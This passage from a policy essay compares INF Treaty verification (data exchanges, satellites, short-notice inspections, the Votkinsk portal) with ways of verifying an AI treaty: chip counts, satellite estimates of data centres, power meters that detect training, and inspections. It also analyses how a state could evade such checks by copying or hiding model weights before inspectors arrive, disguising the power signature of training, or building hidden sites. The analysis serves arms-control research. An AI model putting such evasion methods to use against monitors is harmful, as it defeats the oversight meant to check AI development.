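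A fingerprint identifies one exact version of a model, so it is more precise than anything in the MOU, which described types of missile by their measurements. But fine-tuning a model changes its fingerprint, as does saving the same weights with fewer decimal places, and comparing two fingerprints does not show whether the models are related. A fingerprint also does not show what a model can do or who uses it.

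The entries for tenants and customers matter most for telling military from civilian use, but they are also the least reliable. A satellite can photograph a data centre that a state leaves off its list, but there may be no physical object to reveal an omitted customer. Updates every six months would also miss an army unit that rented chips for one afternoon, unless the treaty required a notice for each new military customer.

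States might also refuse to list military tenants, because an enemy could use the list to choose which data centres to attack. The MOU disclosed the exact positions of missile bases, but both governments had agreed to close those bases within three years. A data centre would stay in use after its owner declared it.

### What copying does to an inventory

The INF inventory worked like a stock ledger. If a missile left Kolosovo, the count there fell by one and the count elsewhere rose by one. The treaty banned production, so the declared total could only fall, and it reached zero when the two governments had destroyed the last missile.

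A weights file does not follow these rules. Suppose it is one terabyte in size, which is 8 trillion bits, and that a data centre sends it over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

The transfer takes about 13 minutes and leaves the original in place. The same link could send 2,700 copies, one after another, in the 25 days that the treaty allowed for a missile's transit, and 432 in the four days between two of the missile's reported positions. If each recipient passed the file on at the same speed, more than 1,000 copies would exist after ten rounds, or about two and a quarter hours. Real networks are somewhat slower, but that hardly changes the comparison.

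Every copy of a model has the same fingerprint, so fingerprints cannot help inspectors count copies. Destroying copies does not help much either. Inspectors who watched a Soviet crew blow up an SS-20 knew that one fewer missile existed, but watching an engineer delete a file confirms only that the file is gone from that disk. Copies of a model with published weights cannot be counted at all, because anybody may have downloaded them.

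One possible answer is to keep the weights inside a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests doing this with strong security and then monitoring the data centre closely. If this worked, a count of copies would be meaningful again. But the security and monitoring would have to begin before anyone made an undeclared copy. The SS-23s are a warning that a state could give a model to an ally the week before signing and then truthfully declare every copy it still had.

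### Counting chips instead

Chips can be tracked in a ledger because nobody can copy one over a network, and a running model needs them. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that states declare their AI chips, that inspectors count them, and that cameras be used to check that none leave. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find, and they note that the chips come from a narrow supply chain. They also want data centres to record how their chips are used, so that a verifier can check whether there is enough unexplained chip time for a forbidden training run.

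*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further by providing a full draft treaty. States would have to report their chips, and monitors would track new ones from production onwards. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit resembles the INF rule on locations, because an undeclared cluster above the limit would be a violation whatever its use.

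Both proposals aim to stop dangerous AI development by anyone, military or civilian. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them. If the 10,000 chips in Hall B were H100s, they could run no more than 769 copies of the model at once, however many files were on the disks. An inspector could establish this useful limit just by counting chips.

The same arithmetic shows that a chip count could miss an army running copies of an existing model. Over 30 days Hall B has 7.2 million chip-hours available. If the register accounted for 7 million of them, the missing 200,000 would be far too few to train a leading model, but enough to run 21 copies of an existing one for the month. The draft treaty would also allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so an army could run a copy of the one-terabyte model on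 them without declaring anything.

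## Satellites and other national technical means

A declaration lists only what a government chooses to report, so each INF party also monitored the other with its own satellites and sensors. Article XII of the treaty protected this monitoring and, at one kind of missile base, made it easier. Similar sensors can now find a large data centre and give a rough idea of how many chips it holds, but they show very little about the models inside or the people who use them.

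### What Article XII required

The first paragraph of Article XII, as published by the U.S. Department of State, provided that each party would check compliance with its own national technical means, in keeping with international law. Each government so accepted that the other would photograph its missile bases from orbit.

The second paragraph barred each party from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors, for example by blinding a camera with a laser, and from using concealment that impeded verification. The ban on concealment had an exception for normal training, maintenance and operations inside a deployment area, the designated zone in which a base's missiles could operate. A crew could therefore keep an SS-20 in a weatherproof shelter, even though the roof hid it from cameras.

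The third paragraph covered bases for road-mobile ballistic missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres. In practice this meant the Soviet SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed and that looked much like the SS-20. Inspectors could visit only listed sites, so a banned SS-20 might have sat unnoticed in an SS-25 garage. The treaty dealt with this in three steps:

1. One party named a base in a request sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres.
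2. Within six hours, the other party opened the roofs of all the launcher shelters there, drove out every missile on its launcher and left them uncovered.
3. The roofs stayed open and the missiles stayed in place until twelve hours after the request arrived.

Each party could make six requests a year, for one base at a time. Former SS-20 bases that now held other missiles were exempt, since inspectors could go there in person. The measure was to last until a treaty on strategic weapons took effect, or for three years at most. No such treaty was ready in time, so the measure lapsed in June 1991.

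### What satellites could see of a missile

The display lasted at least six hours because a satellite is rarely overhead. According to SIPRI's *The technology of verification*, written in the mid-1980s, a photographic satellite circled the Earth in about 90 minutes, during which the Earth turned 22.5 degrees beneath it. Each pass was therefore well to the west of the one before. A party that wanted a clear daylight picture of one base had to time its request to suit the orbit.

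Sharp pictures also covered very little ground. According to SIPRI, a camera as good as the Space Telescope's, at a height of 200 kilometres, would capture an area only 800 metres wide. Photographing the whole Soviet Union in squares of that size would have taken about 35 million pictures. Analysts used wider, coarser images for general surveys and reserved sharp ones for places they already had a reason to examine, which made the coordinates in the data exchange so useful.

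American satellites could spot missile silos by 1961. By the 1980s they could show that a base existed, how many launcher shelters it had, and whether anyone was building a new base. An SS-20 was harder to follow because its crew could drive it away and hide it. Satellites could not show whether a canister held a missile or how many missiles were in closed storage. These gaps help explain why the Pentagon's count of SS-23s was so poor. They mattered more after 2001, when inspections ended and the parties had only national technical means.

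### Estimating the size of a data centre

A data centre is easier to photograph than an SS-20 because it cannot move. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, does the most detailed public tracking of these sites. Its *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

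Analysts can also estimate a data centre's size from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They count the cooling units, measure their fans and look up how much heat such units can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and used a model to estimate 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The towers' water flow, as listed in a permit, corresponds to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

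Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for the power of the computing equipment is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 170 megawatts, that range is about 120 to 240. Misidentifying the type of cooling can produce a much larger error. Analysts at first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

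Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power adds another uncertainty, because some chips need more power for the same performance. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Chinese site has 170 megawatts of computing equipment with the performance of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives figures of 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,190 watts per H100-equivalent. An analyst who knew only the Huawei site's power and assumed it used Google's chips would overestimate its computing capacity by about three-quarters. Satellite images don't show the chips, so Epoch AI usually infers their type from the site's owner and opening date.

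Power connections offer a cross-check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines Colossus, the data centre that xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had said that one new substation would supply 150 megawatts. A second substation in the satellite images was about the same size, so it probably supplied a similar amount, and the utility's later figures matched this estimate. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

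Images can also expose false or outdated paperwork. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where permits covered 15. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The builder reported that month that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

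It is harder to tell whether a finished site is running. At the Huawei site, analysts relied on coloured smears that moving fans left in the images and on water vapour above the towers. Scher and Thiergart also suggest looking for buildings whose temperature hardly changes through the day, because the chips and their cooling run continuously.

Satellites can also measure a power plant's exhaust. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) studied the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus. After February 2026, the plant emitted an average of 870 ± 165 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. The permit for its permanent turbines, which have pollution controls, implied about 47 kilograms an hour, too little for the method to detect. A government could therefore evade this method by fitting such controls or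 using grid power.

None of these signs is unique to AI. SatVu, a company that sells thermal images, published a picture with a resolution of 3.5 metres of a busy data centre in Texas that was a bitcoin mine. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others. That seems too pessimistic for the largest sites, since Epoch AI found that two of the three zones at the Huawei campus had cooling heavy enough for AI and the third did not. But heavy cooling is evidence of densely packed computers, which could be running something other than AI.

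### Looking for undeclared sites

Most of this work starts with a known location. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or earlier research, and then buys images of it. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The database leaves out many small or older sites, so the missing ones are not necessarily hidden. The wide interval shows that even the total is uncertain.

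*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer identify it. Its main evidence is an image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. This is a single small test, and intelligence agencies may do better, but there is a physical reason for the cut-off. A 10-megawatt site needs a bank of cooling equipment that looks out of place on a 2,000-square-metre building, while smaller sites can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel.

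The table combines their figures with the one-terabyte model from the discussion of chip counts, which needs at least 13 H100s.

| H100s | Power | What is visible outside | Data centres of this size or larger | Copies of the model it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 769 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | No separate estimate | 76 |
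| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 | 7 |

The 10-megawatt limit is useful for an agreement on training the most advanced models, because that training takes far more than 10,000 chips. It is much less useful for detecting when an army runs a finished model, because a site a tenth that size could serve a great many officers.

These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case, a seabed site with computing power equal to 100,000 H100s, and finds it feasible but very demanding. The builder would need pressure vessels, which few factories make, and ships to lay power cables, whose movements outsiders can track. Once running,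 the site would be much harder to find. Satellites are therefore most useful against such a site during construction, and a government that finished one before a treaty began would have avoided the stage with the greatest risk of detection. An underground site would be easier to maintain, and its builder could disguise the construction as mining, but outsiders might find it more easily than a seabed site once it was finished.

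Sales records can narrow the search. Epoch AI estimates chip ownership from Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' figures and the spending of the largest cloud companies (*Methodology*, 2026). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, such records link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular company. They expect further work could trace much of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which would still be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. Sales records also identify a chip's buyer, who may not be its user.

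### Which model, and for whom?

Remote sensing is therefore good for locating large sites and useful for roughly estimating how many chips they hold. It shows almost nothing about which model is running, because changing the weights does not alter the building or its cooling equipment.

Who uses a data centre is nearly as hard to determine, even when the customers are civilian. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, a rival developer, as its user, an arrangement that no photograph of the site would reveal. It lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha site but marks the entry "speculative", even though analysts have studied the site closely. Many buildings also have several tenants. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that more than 90% of public data centres use colocation, in which different companies rent racks in the same building.

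Intelligence agencies would look for indirect signs of military use. Each of these signs can lead to both kinds of error, as the table's examples show.

| Sign | How a civilian site could look military | How military use could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry contract | The ministry is buying payroll software | A contractor rents the chips in its own name |
| Fences and armed guards | The host is protecting expensive chips | The army rents racks in an ordinary building |
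| A dedicated cable to a base | The cable carries office email | Officers connect through the public internet |
| Staff with military backgrounds | Veterans have taken civilian jobs | Officers use the model remotely and never visit |
| Intercepted messages | An officer describes a plan that nobody carried out | The traffic is encrypted |

Even a fairly good sign of military use can mislead when most sites are civilian. Suppose a country has 100 large data centres, of which ten serve its armed forces. Eight of the ten have armed guards, but so do 30 of the 90 civilian sites. An agency that treated guards as proof would accuse 38 sites, 30 of them civilian, and miss two military ones. Combining several signs would help only if they were fairly independent, and they often are not, because a host that buys a dedicated cable for a bank may also hire guards for that bank.

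Assumptions about a country can make analysts more likely to misclassify its data centres. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American think tank SCSP, links China's data centre programme to military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between the civilian economy and the armed forces. The policy is a reason to look closely, but if analysts treated it as evidence about each site, every data centre in China would count as military. Chinese analysts could reason the same way about American cloud companies that sell to the Pentagon.

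An intercepted request to the model would be far better evidence than a satellite image of a fence, but a government that published the intercept would show its rival which channel to close. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes national intelligence among six possible layers of verification, but describes its effectiveness as unclear and its findings as hard for third parties to check. It treats satellite images only as a supplement to those six layers.

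### Does AI make the watching better?

AI could strengthen national technical means by searching more images and records than human analysts can. The benefit so far is clearest in records, where Epoch AI often uses AI tools to find and search local permit databases. These can give a site's address, owner and generator capacity.

Attempts to identify facilities from images have had mixed results. *FusionNet* (2025) describes a system that identified Chinese cement plants from heat and infrared data with 90.6% accuracy. Cement plants are an easier target than data centres because their kilns are extremely hot, while data centres give off much milder heat. The Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection of data centres "primarily conceptual" for now, partly because they resemble other industrial buildings. People still do much of the checking. For *Assessing the Carbon Emissions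 and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), researchers reviewed aerial and satellite images by hand to settle on a list of 403 American sites, and used machine learning mainly to fill in missing power figures.

The hiding side can use AI too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between technologies that help a state build a secret bomb and technologies that help others detect it. In one scenario the first group doubles in capability about every two years, and in a faster one every seven months, while inspection budgets stay the same. Another scenario adds three large investments in detectors. The growth rates come from general trends in computing and AI, so the model cannot predict which side will win. It does show that better AI doesn't automatically improve detection, because somebody has to pay for the sensors and analysts.

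Better image-analysis software would probably speed up the search for large data centres and improve the chance of noticing construction early. It will not identify a data centre's customers, because satellite images of the building don't show who they are.

### Opening the roof of a data centre

Article XII's duty not to conceal would be hard to copy. A treaty could forbid covers over cooling equipment, but some standard Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips already have no obvious fans outside. Encrypting customers' traffic is also normal practice. An exception for normal operations would allow both, but without one the rule would outlaw ordinary business.

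Opening a data center's roof would not help much either. The missile display worked because analysts could compare the objects in the photograph with the pictures and measurements in the data exchange. A photograph of racks of chips would show only roughly how much equipment was in a hall, and satellites can sometimes already estimate that from the floor layout before the roof goes on.

One possible substitute is for the host to switch off a declared hall on request for a few hours, while the other party watches by satellite as the fans stop and the building cools. This would test whether the hall's chips depended on the declared power supply, without an inspector inside. It would also interrupt service to every customer using the hall, including any hospital.

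A power meter would be less disruptive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose fixing one to a site's supply, outside the operator's control. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference does not produce this rhythm. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected 96% or more of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

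Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways to disguise the rhythm. The best one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale trials, training an equally good model with this disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing power. The method has not yet been tested on measurements from a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

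The meter shares the open roof's main advantage, since it reveals one agreed fact without letting anyone walk around the site. But it shows only whether a model is being trained. An army using a finished model is running inference, which counts as innocent under this test.

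## Inspecting declared sites

Satellites could not count the missiles in a closed store, so the INF Treaty also let each party send inspectors to the sites the other had declared. Inspectors in a data centre could check things that satellite images don't show, such as the number and type of chips. It would be much harder to find out who uses those chips, partly because the host can copy, move or switch off a model before the inspectors arrive.

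### Four kinds of visit

Article XI of the treaty, as published by the U.S. Department of State, provided for the visits in this table and for resident inspectors at one factory in each country. The figures come from the On-Site Inspection Agency and run to June 1994.

| Visit | When | What the inspectors checked | American visits | Soviet or Russian visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect | Whether each site held what its owner had declared | 117 | 34 |
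| Elimination | When a party destroyed missiles or equipment | Whether the crew followed the agreed procedure | 137 | 109 |
| Closeout | Within 60 days of a site's scheduled closure | Whether the missiles had gone and all related work had stopped | 100 | 27 |
| Short-notice | Until 2001, up to a yearly quota | Whether an open site still matched its declaration, or a closed one was still free of missiles | 105 | 105 |

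Inspectors used the baseline visits to check the data that the two countries had exchanged. The Soviet Union had declared 130 sites and the United States 31, and between 1 July and 29 August 1988 inspectors visited every one that the treaty opened to baseline visits. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency, gives the number of American baseline inspections as 114 in one place and 133 in another, probably because a single inspection sometimes covered more than one site.

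The first American team landed in Moscow on 1 July under Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley. After the required wait of at least four hours, Kelley named an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus, as the site to inspect. The team flew there with its Soviet escorts, began work just after four in the morning and finished in about eight hours.

At elimination sites, inspectors watched crews make the weapons impossible to restore. For an SS-23, the crew burned the missile or blew it up. They then cut the launching mechanism into two roughly equal pieces, away from its joints so that nobody could simply bolt it back together, and sawed at least 85 centimetres off the back of the vehicle. The treaty also let each party destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them, and the Soviet Union disposed of 72 SS-20s this way. An AI treaty could use similar visits to verify that chips are destroyed,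 since an inspector can watch a machine crush them.

The Soviet Union converted some of its former SS-20 bases to hold the permitted SS-25, and American teams could still return to these bases at short notice after their closeout visits.

### A short-notice visit, hour by hour

Each party could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. Each made all 60 visits allowed in the first three years, and by June 1994 each had made all 105 allowed by then.

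To inspect a base in the western Soviet Union, the United States had to send notice at least 16 hours before its inspectors' aircraft landed in Moscow. The notice included the arrival time and the names of up to ten inspectors, but not the name of the base. At least two of the inspectors had to speak Russian. Soviet escorts met them at the airport and examined their equipment to make sure it had no use other than inspection. According to Harahan, American teams carried tape measures, scales, Polaroid cameras, torches, compasses, tamper-indicating seals and a radiation detector.

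The team leader named the base between four and 24 hours after landing. The Soviet side then had one hour to stop any missiles, launchers or support equipment from leaving it, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. Both countries set aside aircraft to meet the nine-hour deadline.

When the inspectors arrived, the escorts told the team leader how many treaty-limited items were at the base and provided a diagram of their locations. Briefings could take no more than an hour. The inspectors then had 24 hours on site. The escorts could agree to eight more hours, but no team extended its visit in the first three years. The inspectors could split into groups of two or more, patrol the perimeter and stand at the exits. No vehicle large enough to carry a treaty-limited item could leave until they had inspected it.

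An inspector who could not identify an object could ask the escorts to explain it. If the explanation did not settle the matter, an escort photographed the object with the inspectors' Polaroid camera and gave each side a print. This produced evidence without letting the inspectors photograph whatever they liked.

Within two hours of finishing the inspection, the team leader gave the escorts a written report in English and Russian. It listed the items the team had seen and any measurements, and the Soviet side could add comments. The team leader and an escort signed it, and each side kept a copy. The report contained no judgment on compliance. The governments could raise unresolved questions in the Special Verification Commission, a joint body the treaty had set up for this purpose.

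### What the inspectors could open

At an active site, inspectors could look inside any building, vehicle or container, or under any cover, large enough to hide a treaty-limited item. In May 1988 the two governments agreed on the smallest items that counted. At American sites these were the second stage of the Pershing II, which was 2.47 metres long and 1.02 metres across, and the BGM-109G cruise missile, which was longer but only about half a metre across. At Soviet sites they were the first stage of the SS-12, the single stage of the SS-23, the SSC-X-4 cruise missile and the launch stand of the SS-4.

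| What the inspectors found | What they could do |
|---|---|
| A shed, crate or vehicle too small for any of these items | Look at it and measure it from outside |
| A crate large enough for a missile that the host said held none | Look inside or weigh it |
| A container that the host said held one missile | Measure it from outside to confirm that it could not hold two |
| A missile, missile stage or launcher | Look at it and measure it from outside |
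| A large room with an entrance too small for any of these items | Nothing more, once the host had shown them the problem |

The treaty itself let inspectors examine launch canisters for permitted missiles only from outside, although they could use the radiation detector. According to Harahan, the two governments agreed in December 1989 to let inspectors look inside one canister at a converted base. After taking radiation measurements, the inspectors could pick a canister at random and have the host open it.

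In the summer of 1988, one American team visited the Soviet elimination sites to get accurate measurements of a randomly chosen missile of each type, along with its launcher and other equipment. Later American teams used those figures. A Soviet team measured American missiles in the same way.

The size rule helped the inspectors and also protected the host's secrets. Inspectors had no right to open a filing cabinet, safe or desk, because no missile would fit inside. The rule gave the host more protection at closed sites, where it might have moved in other weapons. There, the host could choose how to show that a covered object was not a banned missile, for instance by lifting part of the cover or weighing the object.

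All these rights applied only inside the boundary drawn on the site diagram. Inspectors had no right under the treaty to search a barn ten kilometres outside a declared base, even if American analysts suspected that it contained an SS-20. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the American inspection agency, called the arrangement "not an anytime/anywhere regime". In his view, a visit raised confidence about compliance at one particular site.

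### What the visits cost

A quota of twenty visits a year let inspectors reach about 15% of the 130 Soviet sites but 65% of the 31 American ones. In the last five years, when the quota was ten, American teams could reach about 8% of the original Soviet list each year. A Soviet commander hiding a missile would therefore have had fairly good odds of escaping inspection in any one year, though satellites and the ban on production made the missile harder to use.

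Visits also needed many people. Harahan reports an early American estimate of up to 400 staff, including resident inspectors and escorts for Soviet teams, and more than $120 million a year. During the baseline period, the US Air Force flew to the Soviet Union almost daily.

The actual cost is uncertain. GAO's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Implementation* (1991), a review by the US Congress's auditors, found that agencies did not always record treaty costs separately and that the figures left out the salaries of full-time military staff. The review also found that a future treaty would need trained inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before it took effect.

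For an AI treaty, governments would have to train people in both data centres and inspection procedure, and compete with AI companies to hire them. Private owners would also be more involved than under the INF Treaty. A few INF sites belonged to defence contractors, and GAO concluded that such companies should have a chance to respond to proposals affecting their property. Most large data centres belong to companies, and many of their customers have nothing to do with defence.

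### The same visit to a data centre

The hypothetical data centre from earlier has 30,000 chips in Hall A and 10,000 in Hall B, which a defence ministry rents. An AI treaty could let ten inspectors spend 24 hours there, with a diagram of the halls and a list of the chips.

If each server holds eight chips, the site has 5,000 servers. Five pairs of inspectors who took two minutes to check the serial numbers in each server would need more than 33 hours for all of them. They would do better to choose 300 servers at random and spend ten minutes on each, which would take ten hours.

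If the host had lied about 1% of the servers, or 50 of them, the sample would include at least one of those about 95% of the time. But an army could run a copy of the one-terabyte model on just two servers, and the sample would include at least one of them only about 12% of the time. Even if it did, the inspector might notice nothing wrong, because the server could contain exactly the chips the host had declared.

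Seals would save time on later visits, because an inspector who found last year's seal intact would have little need to open that server again. However, technicians regularly open servers to repair them, so many seals would be broken for innocent reasons. A seal also would not stop somebody from loading different software over the network.

The inspectors could also compare the host's records of chip use with its electricity meter. If the records showed Hall B idle all night while the meter showed it drawing nearly full power, the host would have to explain the difference. A small omission would be much harder to find. The site uses 60 megawatts for 40,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. Two undeclared servers with 16 chips between them would use 24 kilowatts, which is 0.16% of Hall B's share of the power and small enough for ordinary changes in the workload to hide.

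Checking the fingerprints of the weights on the sampled servers could interrupt service to customers, and the INF rules barred inspectors from interfering with work at a site. The host could avoid an interruption by first moving customers' requests, such as a hospital's, to another server, but it could use the time this takes to remove a model it wanted to hide from the inspectors.

The inspectors' equipment would also cause mistrust. A host can easily confirm that a tape measure only measures, but a laptop that reads a server's memory might also copy the model's weights. If the host supplied the laptop instead, it might give false results. INF inspectors could store their equipment at the airport between visits, in tamper-proof containers that neither side could reach alone. Similar storage would protect a laptop from tampering between visits, but the host would still need to know what its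 software did.

Inspectors could learn things from interviews that they would not learn from the machines. INF inspectors had to ask their questions through escorts, but an AI treaty could let inspectors speak to staff in private. A technician might know that military officers often visited a particular hall, or that a contractor had rented servers for the army. But the technician might never see customers' encrypted requests, and might reasonably fear punishment for helping a foreign government.

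### Which checks are ready

Counting chips, reading serial numbers and applying seals need no new technology. Harder checks are less developed. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, so a state would have to defeat several of them to cheat. One layer uses security features built into chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three depend on people and include whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but many of the devices have not yet been built or tested against a determined opponent.

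Scher and Thiergart also find that many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible. They are more hopeful about visits, because they think greater access, including physical inspection of data centres, can often make up for the missing technology. This is persuasive for checking the number and type of chips, but less so for telling a military customer from a civilian one.

Inspectors with access to a site could establish who the customer was only if they saw customer records and perhaps the requests themselves. The INF Treaty offers little precedent for such access, since its inspectors learned what they needed from the outside of a missile.

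### A file that fits in a pocket

The size rule does not work for model weights, because a one-terabyte file fits on a solid-state drive smaller than a paperback. If the drafters set the limit at the size of that drive, inspectors could search every drawer, bag and coat in the building. The host would lose the protection that the rule gave a missile base, and inspectors guarding the doors could still miss a copy sent out over a cable.

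The rule would work better for servers. A typical server with eight H100 chips is about 90 centimetres deep, 48 wide and 36 high, and weighs about 130 kilograms. Inspectors could search every space large enough to hold one without searching desks. They might miss a few loose chips, but they would have a good chance of finding a hidden room full of servers.

Nine hours' notice would also give a host time to hide a model. The treaty could allow a base an hour to close its gates because a missile had to leave on a large vehicle. In that hour, a host could send four copies of the one-terabyte model elsewhere, at 13 minutes per transfer. By the time the inspectors arrived, it could have deleted the original and loaded the declared model in its place.

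The drafters could shorten the notice or keep inspectors near the largest sites, but the host would still learn of the inspectors' arrival before they reached a server. Freezing the machines immediately would prevent a switch, but it would also cut off every civilian customer using the hall.

### What one day shows about the next

Because the treaty banned production and required notice of each transit, a count of missiles remained useful after the inspectors left. If they found 144 missiles in a store on Monday, they had good reason to expect 144 on Tuesday. A count of 10,000 chips would also remain useful, because moving them would take lorries and a lot of work.

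A finding about how a model is used could be out of date within minutes. A defence ministry could stop sending requests when inspectors arrived and start again when they left. A freight company and an army could take turns on the same servers, so even an accurate record of who used them one day would not show who used them the next.

More visits would help only if they surprised the customer. Suppose the army used a server in Hall A on one day in ten, and inspectors came on 20 random days in the year. If the army had no warning, inspectors would have about an 88% chance each year of visiting on at least one day of military use. With nine hours' notice, the army could wait until the inspectors had left. Even if all 20 visits were to this data centre and each lasted 24 hours, inspectors would be absent for about 95% of the year.

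Inspectors would therefore need records of what happened between visits, in a form the host could not alter. They might show that Hall B had run only the declared model since the last visit. To show what the model was for, the records would also have to include information about the customers and their requests, which a hospital would want to keep from foreign inspectors as much as an army would.

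## Monitoring the factory gate and protecting secrets

The INF Treaty's short-notice visits did not cover missile factories. This mattered most at Votkinsk, a Soviet plant that had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the similar-looking SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two governments therefore agreed to station inspectors permanently outside the gates of Votkinsk and one American plant to check what came out. An AI treaty could put monitors at the edge of a data centre, but most of the traffic leaving it is encrypted.

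### Why one Soviet plant needed a permanent watch

Article VI prohibited the production of banned missiles and their stages, the rocket sections that fire one after another. As an exception, its second paragraph allowed a party to build a permitted missile with one stage "outwardly similar" to a stage of a banned missile, if the two stages were not interchangeable and no other stage was similar. The Soviet Union needed this exception for the SS-25.

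According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 and SS-25 had similar-looking first stages and canisters of about the same size and weight, and they left the plant in similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, so an inspector facing a closed canister might have to find a difference of 20 centimetres.

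Article XI gave each party the right to monitor the exits of any plant where the other assembled such a look-alike missile. The United States had no such plant, so for reciprocity it opened Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, to monitoring. That plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. Monitoring at both plants was due to end at midnight on 31 May 2001, according to a joint statement published by the US government's International Information Programs.

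Votkinsk only assembled missiles, using motors and canisters from other factories. Watching its gate could not reveal a secret assembly line elsewhere. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk from late 1988, Lajoie admitted that the Soviets were not most likely to cheat at the one site where 30 Americans lived. But without those Americans, it would have been the easiest place to cheat, since the plant already had the workers, the tools and a good reason to ship large missiles.

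### The routine at the two gates

The first teams arrived on 2 July 1988, with 24 Americans at Votkinsk and 21 Soviets at Magna. Each side could have up to 30 inspectors at its site, and none of them could enter the plant. A few officers from the American inspection agency ran the Votkinsk team, and most of the others were civilians from a contractor, Hughes Technical Services. The team lived on about a hectare of land next to the plant and worked 12-hour shifts, day and night. They had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound, and Soviet escorts went with them.

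Once all the equipment was working, a missile left Votkinsk in these steps:

1. Soviet officials told the inspectors that a shipment large enough to be an SS-20 was coming, and whether it contained a missile.
2. Sensors in the ground set off an alarm as the railcar approached. An infrared scanner measured its outline, and a computer compared this with the dimensions of an SS-20.
3. The inspectors climbed into the railcar and measured the length and diameter of the canister.
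4. They sent the railcar through CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the second stage inside the canister.
5. Up to eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look at the missile itself.

Vehicles below the size limit could drive away freely, so the limit mattered greatly. In May 1988, a disagreement over 66 centimetres of canister length reopened a deal that the American Secretary of State had just announced was complete. Officials had to amend the document by telephone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Announcement From Shultz Was Premature*.

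The inspectors also patrolled the fence. Under the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989, they had to announce each patrol in advance. They could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved anything over or through it.

The Soviet inspectors at Magna did the same job with much simpler equipment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989) reported. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left Magna each week. The table combines details from that article with the rules in the memorandum.

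| | Votkinsk | Magna |
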